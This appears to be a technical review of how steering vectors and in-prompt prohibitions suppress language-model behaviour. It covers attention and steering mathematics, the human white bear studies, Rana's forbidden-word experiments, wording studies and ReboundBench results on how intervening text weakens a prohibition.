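# Steering vectors and in-context warnings as ways to suppress unwanted model behaviour, and how retrieved text can bring the behaviour back

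## How a warning in the prompt and an edit to activations each work

Steering vectors and in-context warnings are two ways to suppress an unwanted behaviour in a large language model while it runs, without retraining it. An in-context warning is text in the prompt that tells the model not to do, say or think of something. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an engineer adds to or subtracts from the model's internal calculations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Anyone who can prompt a model can write a warning, but steering requires access to those internal calculations, so most experiments on it use small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

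A warning has to name or describe the behaviour it forbids, and that mention alone may make the behaviour more likely. Psychologists studied a similar problem in people in the 1980s, when they asked students not to think of a white bear. A steering vector doesn't mention the behaviour, but the model still processes the text it is given. Many systems give the model documents, search results or the outputs of software tools along with the user's question, and this retrieved text may bring the behaviour back under either method.

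### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is all the text it can read when it produces the next token: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation, any retrieved text and the model's own output so far. The model first turns each token into an activation, a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model). The activations then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates something from each token's activation and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

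Part of each layer works on every token separately. The other part, attention, moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads, and each head multiplies a token's activation by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Very roughly, the query describes what the current token is looking for, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is what the head copies if the two match. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, give the standard formula:

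Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and D is the number of entries in each key. To score each token, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key (it multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products), then divides by √D. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to one. The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

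After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

The keys and values of earlier tokens, including those in a warning or a document, do not change as the text grows, so the system stores them in a key-value cache. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the model fills this cache while processing the prompt (prefill), then adds a key and value at every layer for each new token (decoding).

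### What a warning adds, and what a document adds

The model processes a warning as ordinary tokens, each with keys and values that later tokens can read. For example, suppose "Do not mention bears" is four tokens and, in one head, a later token's query scores 2 with "bears" and 0 with each of the other three. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weight on "bears" among these four tokens is 7.39/(7.39 + 3), or 71%, so this head mostly copies forward the value of the forbidden word.

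Whether the value of "bears" includes the negation depends on the layer and the word order. In the first layer, the value comes from the word alone. In later layers, it can also include the negation if "not" came before "bears", because the token may have attended to "not" in an earlier layer. In "Bears: do not mention them", the negation comes after "bears", so only later tokens can combine the two.

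Retrieved text enters in the same way. The system pastes it into the context window, perhaps between markers, and the same matrices turn it into keys and values. If we add to the example a 20-token passage that mentions bears five times, again with a score of 2 for each mention and 0 for every other token, the weight on "bears" in the warning falls from 71% to 12%, and the five mentions in the passage together take 59%. These scores are invented, and a real model has many heads, some of which may track instructions closely. But the weights in any head must sum to one, so a document that matches the query reduces the weight on everything else, including the warning. Only measurement can show how much a prohibition changes the probability of the forbidden word in practice.

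### How a steering vector is made and applied

To build a steering vector, researchers collect one set of examples that show the behaviour and one set that do not, such as harmful and harmless requests. They run the model on both sets and record the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. The vector is the mean of the first set's activations minus the mean of the second's. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) uses this method, called contrastive activation addition or "difference in means". Averaging removes much of what is specific to single examples, such as their topic or length, and ideally leaves the consistent difference between the two sets.

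In a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations are (5, 5) and (3, 7) for examples with the behaviour, with mean (4, 6), and (2, 1) and (0, 3) for examples without it, with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

Now a new activation arrives, h = (4, 2). Its component along v is the dot product h·v = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. There are two common edits:

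- Addition replaces h with h + m·v, where the number m sets the strength and a negative m suppresses the behaviour. With m = −2 the result is (2.8, 0.4), whose component along v is 2. With m = −4 it is (1.6, −1.2), and the component is 0.
- Ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v. Here that also gives (1.6, −1.2).

The two edits give the same result at m = −4 only because this activation had a component of exactly 4. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's own component. For h = (0, 1), the component is 0.8. Ablation takes it to 0, while addition with m = −4 gives (−2.4, −2.2), which has a component of −3.2. In this example, ablation also pushes the component below its normal level for harmless text, since the mean activation without the behaviour, (1, 2), has a component of 2.2.

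Neither edit stops later layers from writing along v again. If a head two layers later attends to a matching passage in a document and adds 3v to the residual stream, the ablated activation again has a component of 3 along v. Some researchers therefore repeat the ablation at every layer.

The strength m has no natural value. Researchers usually find it by trial, and it can be large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with the changes that occur naturally in a model's activations. A Qwen model had to turn present tense into past, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained worked examples, and in one version the researchers shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer made sense. On the shuffled prompts, a related type of steering vector, built from the outputs of selected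 attention heads, restored much of the correct behaviour, reaching 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The reference effect came from overwriting the final token's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers with those from the correct prompt. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations. Steering with vectors of natural length had almost no effect, and the same was true of copying in the correct activation at the chosen layer alone.

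A successful edit can therefore push the output in the right direction by putting the model in an unusual state, one it would not have reached without the edit. The evidence comes from only two tasks, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well on them. Both tasks involve inducing a behaviour, whereas this report is mostly about suppressing one. Still, the finding is a reason not to conclude that a steered model no longer represents a behaviour just because it has stopped showing it.

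### Which tokens the edit reaches

An engineer also has to choose which positions to steer. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried four options with difference-in-means vectors. For each option, they looked for the smallest strength at which most answers were corrupted or incoherent.

| Tokens steered | Stored keys and values that the edit changes directly | Strength limit, Gemma-2B-IT | Strength limit, Llama2-7B-Chat |
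|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | Those of the whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | Those of one token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | Those of the answer so far | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | All of them | 3 | 3 |

The same steering strength therefore has very different effects in different experiments. A strength of 20 has a moderate effect when applied to output tokens, but it severely degrades the model's output when applied to a whole prompt.

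Steering only the output tokens leaves the keys and values of the prompt and the documents intact. Attention can still read every word of them. What changes is the reading side: above the edited layer, the new tokens have different queries. *DISCO* (2025) proves a small result that helps here. If one adds the same vector c to every key in a head, each score q·k becomes q·k + q·c. The extra term is the same for all tokens, the softmax cancels it, and the attention weights stay as they were. If one adds a vector to the query instead, each score changes by a different amount, and attention shifts towards the tokens whose keys line up with the addition. (The cancellation also fails if the edit reaches the keys of some tokens and not others.)

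*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering the queries moved attention away from tokens the model needed for its task, even though those tokens' keys were unchanged. The effect grew with steering strength. This shift in attention is a side effect, and perhaps not the main way steering works. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores at their unsteered levels, and steering for or against refusal lost only 8.83% of its performance. This suggests that the vector acted mostly through the value vectors that attention carries.

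Steering while the model reads the prompt is a deeper change because it alters what goes into the cache, but only in the layers after the edit. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that an edit to the output of layer 10 has an effect only from layer 11 on. The first ten layers still hold every token's original keys and values, and later tokens can still attend to them.

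Bao and colleagues trained vectors that steer just four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt, and compared them with vectors that steer the whole sequence. The aim was to insert a concept into answers, with a language model as judge and scores from 0 to 2. The four-token version works mainly through the cache: the edited keys and values sit there and every later token can draw on them. It did far less damage. On a short test of school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-32B got 97% right without steering, 78% with four steered tokens and under 7% with the whole sequence steered. (These are the figures for the plainer of their two training methods, as are those below.)

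Other text overrode the lighter edit, four-token steering, more easily than full-sequence steering. In prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the score for the concept's presence in Gemma2-2B's answers was 0.33 with four-token steering and 1.18 with full-sequence steering. In Qwen2.5-32B both scored about 1.02, so model size seems to matter a good deal. The researchers also tested a warning directly against a vector by rewriting the user's instructions to forbid the concept that the steering was promoting. In Qwen2.5-32B, the overall score fell from 0.92 to 0.91 with full-sequence steering, from 1.05 to 0.71 with four-token steering, and from 1.06 to 0.13 with a plain prompt asking for the concept. (The scores before and after average over different numbers of concepts, so small differences mean little.) In this test, at least, new text overrode earlier text much more easily than it overrode a vector.

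Steering vectors can also be added to the model's key-value cache instead of its activations. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt, then added vectors to the stored key and value of a single token at every layer, once, before the answer began. They used this to draw out step-by-step reasoning, and they argue that it is more stable than editing activations. An activation edit repeated at each new token affects later layers and later tokens, where it can compound. The cached entries of past tokens no longer pass through the network, so an edit to them does not build up in this way. A later section covers a defence that steers only the tokens of the retrieved text.

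### The white bear in people

The suspicion that a prohibition can backfire comes from psychology. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say aloud everything that came to mind. For the first five minutes, half of them tried not to think of a white bear and rang a bell whenever they did. For the next five minutes, they tried to think of one. The other half did the same tasks in reverse order. The researchers counted bell rings and spoken mentions of the bear.

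Suppression helped considerably but was incomplete. Students who began by suppressing the thought signalled it 6.30 times on average, a little more than once a minute. When the experimenter then told these students to think of the bear, they signalled it 22.06 times, against 16.38 for the students who had thought of it from the start. A second experiment found a larger gap, 34.05 against 15.47. It also included a group who had to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and their later count was only 21.00. Wegner and colleagues explained the rebound by association. In their account, a person avoiding a thought turns to whatever is at hand, such as the light switch or the furniture, and these things later serve as reminders of the bear, whereas a single fixed distracter leaves fewer reminders.

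*Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) set out the theory that Wegner developed from this. Trying to control one's mind starts two processes. An operating process searches for thoughts that fit the goal (anything except bears), and a monitoring process searches for signs of failure (bears). The operating process takes more mental capacity. When stress or a second task uses up that capacity, the monitoring process may outweigh it, and the person thinks of the bear more because they tried not to. In a later review, Wegner (2009) conceded that the unwanted thought returns during suppression only sporadically when people report their thoughts, but shows up much more readily in measures that detect automatic signs of it.

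*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 83 effects from 31 studies. Each effect is the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation, with positive values meaning that suppression backfired. When people had nothing else to do, the average effect during suppression was −1.38, so suppression worked well. Under mental load, such as having to remember a string of digits, it was +0.34. The evidence is weaker for the rebound after suppression, which is the most famous part of the white bear story. The rebound averaged +0.19 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

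### Two forms of the effect

All of these results depend on the comparison group. In the 1987 experiments, the students who were not suppressing the thought of the bear were told to think of it. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept that comparison and excluded "free thought" controls, in which people think about whatever they like.

The white bear effect in language models can refer to a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that prohibiting a concept leaves it more active or more likely than saying nothing about it. The stronger claim is that the concept is also more active or more likely than after an ordinary mention. Suppose a model writes "bear" in 0.1% of its answers when the prompt doesn't mention bears, in 3% after a passing mention, and in 1% after "do not mention bears". The weaker claim is true in this case because the prohibition raised the rate tenfold, but the stronger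 claim is false because the rate is lower than after a passing mention.

Priming is enough to explain the weaker form. Any text that names bears adds keys and values about bears, and the "not" may cancel only part of their influence. The stronger form would need an additional mechanism that makes forbidding a thing promote it more than naming it does. In people, that mechanism could be the monitoring process described by the theory of ironic processes. The design of a forward pass includes no obvious counterpart, although training could in principle produce something similar.

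The human studies do not match either form exactly. They compared suppression with an order to concentrate on a bear, which is a higher baseline than a passing mention, so the backfiring under mental load is, if anything, more extreme than the stronger form requires. The studies also had no group that heard nothing about bears, so they cannot show whether the weaker form holds in people. With a model, an experimenter can run all the conditions and measure the concept in the output probabilities or in the activations. The two measures may differ, because the bear can stay strongly represented in the residual stream throughout an answer that never uses the word.

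## Forbidding one word: 40,000 answers from Qwen2.5

A simple way to test a model for the white bear effect is to ask it a question with a one-word answer and forbid that answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". The prompts cover facts, idioms, everyday knowledge, and creative or deliberately surreal sentences.

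Each prompt had two versions. The first asked for a one-word answer, and the second added an instruction not to use the obvious answer, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer". Rana randomly sampled 16 answers to the second version of each prompt, 40,000 in all, and counted an answer as a violation if it contained the forbidden word.

This design compares prompts that forbid the word with prompts that don't mention it, so it can test only the weaker form of the white bear effect. Testing the stronger form would also require prompts that mention the word without forbidding it.

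Rana posted the first version of the paper in January 2026 and later revised it. The revision has the same basic design, but many of the numbers changed, and Rana gave up the main explanation for why prohibitions fail.

### How pressure predicts violations

Some words are harder to forbid than others. Rana's measure of this is semantic pressure, or P0, which is the probability that the model answers with the word X when nothing forbids it. The model can write a word in several ways ("Paris", "paris", "PARIS"), so P0 adds up the probabilities of all of them. If a spelling takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

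P0 = Σ over spellings of [P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …]

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "paris" 0.05, and writes "PARIS" as two tokens with probabilities 0.02 and 0.5. Then P0 = 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.66. P1 is the same sum when the prompt includes the prohibition. P0 − P1 measures how much the prohibition suppressed the word.

In the revision, Rana fitted this curve to the answers:

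violation probability = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76·P0)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. At P0 = 0.1, x is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which gives about 6%. At P0 = 0.9, x is −0.466, which gives about 39%. The measured rates were 5% for the lowest-pressure prompts, which is close to the curve, and 44% for the highest-pressure prompts, which is somewhat above it.

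The curve may fit less well in between. Version 1 lists measured violation rates of 9%, 20%, 20%, 21% and 46% for five equal ranges of P0, which looks more like two steps than a smooth curve. At P0 = 0.7, the curve predicts 31%, but the measured rate was 21%. Only 391 of the 2,500 prompts fell in the three middle ranges, so the fit depends mostly on prompts at the two ends. The safer conclusion is that prompts with very high pressure produce far more violations than prompts with very low pressure, although Rana described the relationship as tight, with the curve explaining 78% of the variance.

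The prohibition clearly helps on prompts where the model would have given the obvious answer at least 80% of the time, cutting this to 44%. Its effect is less clear when P0 is low. The revised curve gives a violation rate of 5% at P0 = 0 and stays above P0 until P0 reaches about 6%. Taken literally, this means that forbidding a word makes it more likely if P0 is below about 6%, and less likely otherwise. But a sigmoid never reaches zero, so the fit would show something like this even if the effect didn't exist. The lowest range is also too coarse to settle the question, because it groups together all prompts with P0 under 20%.

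In version 1, Rana wrote that higher pressure causes more violations. The experiment doesn't show that, because Rana didn't vary the pressure while keeping the question fixed. A high-pressure prompt probably also has no other good answer. If the model is forbidden to say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it has to answer wrongly, refuse or break the rule. Some violations may therefore come from a conflict between the instructions to answer the question and to avoid the word, without any priming.

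### Priming failure and override failure

Comparing P0 with P1 for each prompt is a more direct test of whether naming a word backfires. Rana distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a priming failure, the prohibition raises the word's probability, so P1 is higher than P0. In an override failure, the prohibition lowers the word's probability, but not enough to keep the model from using it.

In the revision, naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures, and the prohibition lowered it, but not enough, in another 40%. About a third of failures fit neither group, presumably because the prohibition barely changed the probability.

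Naming the word also raised its probability in 13% of successes. If a fifth of all prompts end in failure, which is close to the rate in version 1, the prohibition raised the word's probability in 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 13%, or about 16%, of prompts. Roughly two thirds of those still ended in success, because a word can become several times more likely and still be unlikely. So the weaker form of the white bear effect occurs in this model, but only for a minority of prompts.

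Sorting prompts by outcome also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Prompts with a high P1 are more likely to be failures, and a high P1 also makes P0 − P1 small or negative. Even if the prohibition worked the same way on every prompt, with some random variation, the failures would show weaker suppression than the successes. This affects both the comparison of 27% with 13% and a headline result of version 1, in which the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 22.8 percentage points in successes and 5.2 points in failures.

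### The attention explanation that Rana withdrew

Version 1 attributed 87.5% of failures to priming because Rana counted priming differently. Rana compared how much attention the forbidden word in the instruction and "do not" each received at the start of the answer. If the word received more, Rana counted the failure as priming, even if the prohibition had lowered the word's probability. The idea is plausible, since an attention head can copy a word forward without its "not".

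But version 1 didn't report how often the same pattern appears when the prohibition works. The revision reports that the pattern appears in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The pattern can't explain the failures if it is slightly more common in successes, so Rana dropped the explanation.

The averages in version 1 already pointed this way. For prompts with P0 above 0.8, the forbidden word received a share of 0.205 of the attention within the instruction in failures and 0.200 in successes. "Do not" received 0.141 and 0.142. The word beat the negation by a similar margin whether or not the model obeyed. (In Llama, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that a few heads attended more to a prohibited concept than to a requested one, though the average over all heads was slightly lower.)

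| | Version 1 | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | sigmoid(−2.40 + 2.27·P0) | sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76·P0) |
| Violations at lowest pressure | 9% | 5% |
| Violations at highest pressure | 46% | 44% |
| Priming failures | 87.5% (by attention or raised probability) | 27% (by raised probability) |
| Override failures | 12.5% | 40% |
| More attention to the word than to "do not", in failures | No separate figure | 90% |
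| More attention to the word than to "do not", in successes | No figure | 93% |

One of version 1's examples, an override failure about the currency of Brazil, also can't be right. The prohibition supposedly lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92, to 0.82, so it would have been 1.74 without the prohibition.

### The last few layers

Rana also looked for the point in the forward pass where the forbidden word wins. The main tool was the logit lens. A researcher applies the model's final conversion, from activation to word probabilities, after an earlier layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there:

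P(X at layer ℓ) = softmax(W·h)ₓ

Here h is the activation after layer ℓ, W is the matrix that turns activations into scores, and the subscript indicates the probability of X.

In version 1, the probability of the forbidden word stayed below 0.01% through layer 20, then rose steeply from layer 21 to layer 27 (the last, since numbering starts at 0). The final probability was 0.71 without the prohibition and 0.66 with it for prompts that ended in failure, and 0.30 and 0.08 for prompts that ended in success. Despite the low values in early layers, the model may already have computed the answer there, in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

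The part of a layer that isn't attention is called the feed-forward network. Rana calculated the logit-lens probability before the layer, after adding the attention output, and again after adding the feed-forward output. The first change is attention's contribution and the second is the feed-forward network's. At layer 27 in version 1, with the prohibition in the prompt, they were:

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
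|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.048 | +0.097 | +0.049 |
| Failure | −0.132 | +0.386 | +0.254 |

Attention pushed against the forbidden word in both groups, and pushed harder in failures. The feed-forward network pushed towards the word and outweighed attention. This fits the idea of an override, in which a strong association learned in training (France with Paris) overcomes a real but weaker signal from the instruction.

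The fourfold gap between +0.386 and +0.097 arises partly because the same push changes a middling probability much more than a small one, though. Adding 1 to a word's log odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else) raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 5% to 12.5%. The failures started with much higher probabilities, so an identical push from the feed-forward network would have raised them more.

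To test for cause and effect, Rana used activation patching, which means running the model on two prompts, copying an activation from one run into the other, and seeing how the output changes. Version 1 applied it to 769 prompts with P0 of at least 0.8. Rana copied the residual stream from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, one layer at a time.

Replacing it in layers 0 to 17 lowered the probability of the forbidden word by 10 to 22 percentage points. The effect shrank in layers 18 to 22 and was almost zero at layer 23. In layers 24 to 27, the replacement raised the probability by 3 to 7 points. Rana concluded that layers 23 to 27 cause the violations.

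I would expect the opposite sign in the early layers.

The run without the prohibition contained nothing about avoiding the word, so copying its activations should have made the word more likely or had no effect. Rana suggests that these activations somehow support suppression in later layers. A simpler possibility is that copying activations between prompts that differ in length and content disrupts the calculation and makes any confident answer less likely. Copying in activations from an unrelated prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but version 1 doesn't include that control.

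The late-layer result is also weaker than it looks. By the last layer, the activation almost completely determines the answer, so copying it from the run without the prohibition brings back that run's answer, whatever caused the failure. And because Rana replaced the whole residual stream, the test can't separate the effect of the feed-forward networks from that of attention.

Work on other models suggests that feed-forward networks don't always work against a negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They found that attention heads and feed-forward neurons together suppress the retrieval of "Madrid" and promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) does support the idea that suppression is real but insufficient. Negating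 a prompt consistently shifted the models' scores in the right direction, but often not by enough to change which answer scored higher.

### Does different wording help?

In version 1, Rana advised against naming the forbidden word and suggested three alternatives: forbid a whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), say what to do instead, or describe the word without using it. Rana didn't test any of them. The advice was also based on the claim that priming causes 87.5% of failures, and it looks less compelling now that the figure is 27%.

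Common advice is to tell a model what to do rather than what not to do. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each, and keeping negative instructions for hard boundaries such as not exposing private data. Developers still use negative instructions fairly often. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts in software code, found at least one in about 31% of prompts, although they made up only 7% of all instructions.

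Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of the two styles in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They kept the task and the requirement the same and changed only the wording. In one test, the answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time when the instruction was positive, 55.3% when it was a direct negative and 44.3% when it used "avoid".

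Negative wording did worse because the models more often left out the keyword, which the instruction required them to use once. With a seventh model included, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% with positive wording to 47.5% with the direct negative and 58.9% with "avoid". Answers that used the keyword too often became rarer, whereas priming would have made them more common. The models seem to have responded to a negative sentence about a word by avoiding the word.

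The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini scored 70.3% with positive wording and 9.3% with "avoid", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.0% and 91.0%. On other tests, the wording still affected some newer or larger models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the required number of words 80.7% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words" and 24.0% of the time when told "Use no word count except N".

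Factors other than negation also matter. On the same word-count task, nine models averaged 54.9% with the short positive instruction and 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". But a positive sentence with the number at the end scored almost as low, at 36.7%. When Zhan and colleagues asked for output in JSON, a structured data format, "avoid" did best, with 20.6% against 13.1% for positive wording. That reversal came mostly from GPT-4o mini.

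Two studies of coding agents, which edit software with some independence, had different results. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested how well agents follow a file of standing instructions. Agents followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct positive instructions in two combinations of agent and model, one with Claude Sonnet 5 and the other with gpt-oss-120b.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found the opposite pattern in how useful the rules were. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a list of 18 rules and removed them one at a time to see how many of 35 programming tasks it still solved. The three rules that clearly helped were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", while the four that clearly hurt were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". A split this clean would arise by chance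 2.9% of the time, but it is no longer significant if the threshold for a clear effect is raised from 5 to 10 percentage points.

These two results can both be true because the first study measured whether agents obeyed a rule, and the second measured whether the rule helped them finish the task. An agent may break a prohibition fairly often and still do better work with it than without it.

When the aim is to keep out one particular word, there may be no positive wording to use instead, so the remaining option is to describe the word without naming it. There is little evidence that this works better than naming it. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated the original answer to 37–71% of negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" That question never names Madrid, so priming by the forbidden word can't explain those failures. The comparison is loose, because a negated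 question isn't quite the same as an instruction to avoid a word.

Ramnauth and Scassellati directly compared naming the forbidden concept with describing it, in longer answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Both kinds of prohibition cut explicit mentions to zero, compared with 10.0% with no instruction and 48.3% when the prompt asked for the concept. The test therefore can't show which works better, but it does show that naming a concept doesn't always backfire.

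Naming the forbidden words also worked well in a harder test. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain related words that a description would naturally include. Gemma-3-4b kept to the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions without seeing the list of forbidden words, and in 91.2% with the list in its prompt. For gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning switched off, the rate rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, and with reasoning it reached 97.4%.

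Prohibitions worked much better on Gemma-3-4b than on the model Rana tested, even though Gemma-3-4b is smaller, probably because its answers could be longer. A description of up to 30 words can avoid a forbidden word in many ways, but a one-word answer often can't avoid it. Rana's violation rates therefore probably overstate how often a prohibition fails in ordinary writing, at least for a single word.

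If a word must never appear, software can also block it by setting the probability of its tokens to zero at every step. When Candussio and colleagues tried this, Gemma's rate rose to 98.5%. Almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word, which wasn't blocked.

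## Placing other text between a prohibition and the answer: ReboundBench

In Rana's test, the model answered immediately after the prohibition. In practice, a warning is often in the system prompt, and documents, search results and earlier turns of the conversation come between it and the answer. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such text in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, using ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts.

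Each prompt gives a topic, forbids a word and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler text, which never contains the forbidden word. One prompt starts "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep" and continues with text about cows and pigs. Semantic filler is coherent text on the topic, syntactic filler is grammatical but has little content, and repetition restates what is already in the prompt.

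At the end of the filler, the researchers measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word, rather than having the models write answers. They used nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion). Several, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, are base models, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, so there is little reason to expect them to obey a prohibition.

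### Two scores

Mann and colleagues defined two scores. The surprisal difference compares the forbidden word's probability after some amount of filler with its probability after the maximum amount:

surprisal difference = log₂ P(X after this much filler) − average log₂ P(X after the most filler)

The average covers the longest 5% of fillers for each model. The result is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio between the two probabilities. If the probability of "sheep" is 1/16 right after the prohibition and 1/1,024 after the longest fillers, the surprisal difference is −4 − (−10) = 6 bits, so the word is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely right after the prohibition. Mann and colleagues count any positive value as rebound, their term for a prohibition that backfires.

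The suppression score compares prompts with and without the prohibition, with the same amount of filler:

suppression score = average of [log P(X without the prohibition) − log P(X with it)]

Here a negative value means rebound. If "sheep" has a probability of 1/256 when the prompt only asks for text about a farm, and 1/16 when the prompt also forbids sheep, the score is −4 using base-2 logarithms.

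The suppression score measures much more directly whether a prohibition backfires, but Mann and colleagues published no values for it. All their results on filler use the surprisal difference.

### Filler type and length

The table shows the total rebound for each model and type of filler. The total is the area under the surprisal-difference curve, with negative stretches counted as zero. The horizontal axis runs from 0 (the shortest filler) to 1 (the longest), so the area is also the average rebound in bits. The last column gives the point on that axis where the rebound falls to half its peak, as a range over the three types of filler.

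| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition | Point of half rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.05–0.09 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 | 0.05–0.13 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 0.06–0.18 |
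| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 | 0.06–0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05–0.95 |

Mann and colleagues report that semantic filler produces the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The means over the nine models follow this order (2.65 bits for semantic filler, 2.17 for syntactic filler and 1.45 for repetition), but only four of the models show it in full. In Bloom-560M, repetition produced slightly more rebound than semantic filler, and in Qwen3-14B, syntactic filler produced the most.

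According to the abstract, rebound also "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors", but the part about length doesn't fit the curves. Rebound fell to half its peak within the first 23% of the axis in every case except GPT-OSS-20B with repetition, which had no positive rebound to halve. This part of the axis may cover very little text, because the axis ranks the fillers by length and Mann and colleagues sampled the lengths in powers of two. If the lengths were 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, all equally common, the first quarter of the axis would cover fillers of at most two tokens. If the shortest filler after zero was 64 tokens, the first quarter would still reach only about 64 tokens.

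So rebound weakened as the filler got longer. The abstract of a later version of *Don't Think of the White Bear*, in the University of California's eScholarship repository, still includes the claims about semantic filler and repetition but omits the one about longer filler.

Size doesn't explain the differences between models. In a regression on the surprisal difference, GPT-NeoX-20B scored only 0.37 bits higher than Bloom-560M, a model about 36 times smaller, and the gap was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for prompts that share a forbidden word. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 4.8 bits lower than Bloom-560M, close to Pythia-410M's score.

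GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, at 10.7 bits below Bloom. Bloom's own average was only about 3 bits, so the average for GPT-OSS-20B must have been well below zero. This means the forbidden word was usually less likely soon after the prohibition than after the longest fillers, as one would expect if the prohibition works at first and then wears off. Mann and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model's architecture or training on more synthetic data, but they didn't test either.

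Models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative continuations about the same concept tended to have longer-lasting rebound, with a correlation of about 0.44. If that correlation was calculated from one value per model, one at least this strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

### A recent mention or a prohibition?

A positive surprisal difference doesn't show that the prohibition backfired, because any sentence that mentions sheep would probably produce one, whether or not it forbids them. Language models often repeat recent words, and with no filler the forbidden word is almost the last thing in the prompt. Longer filler moves the word further back.

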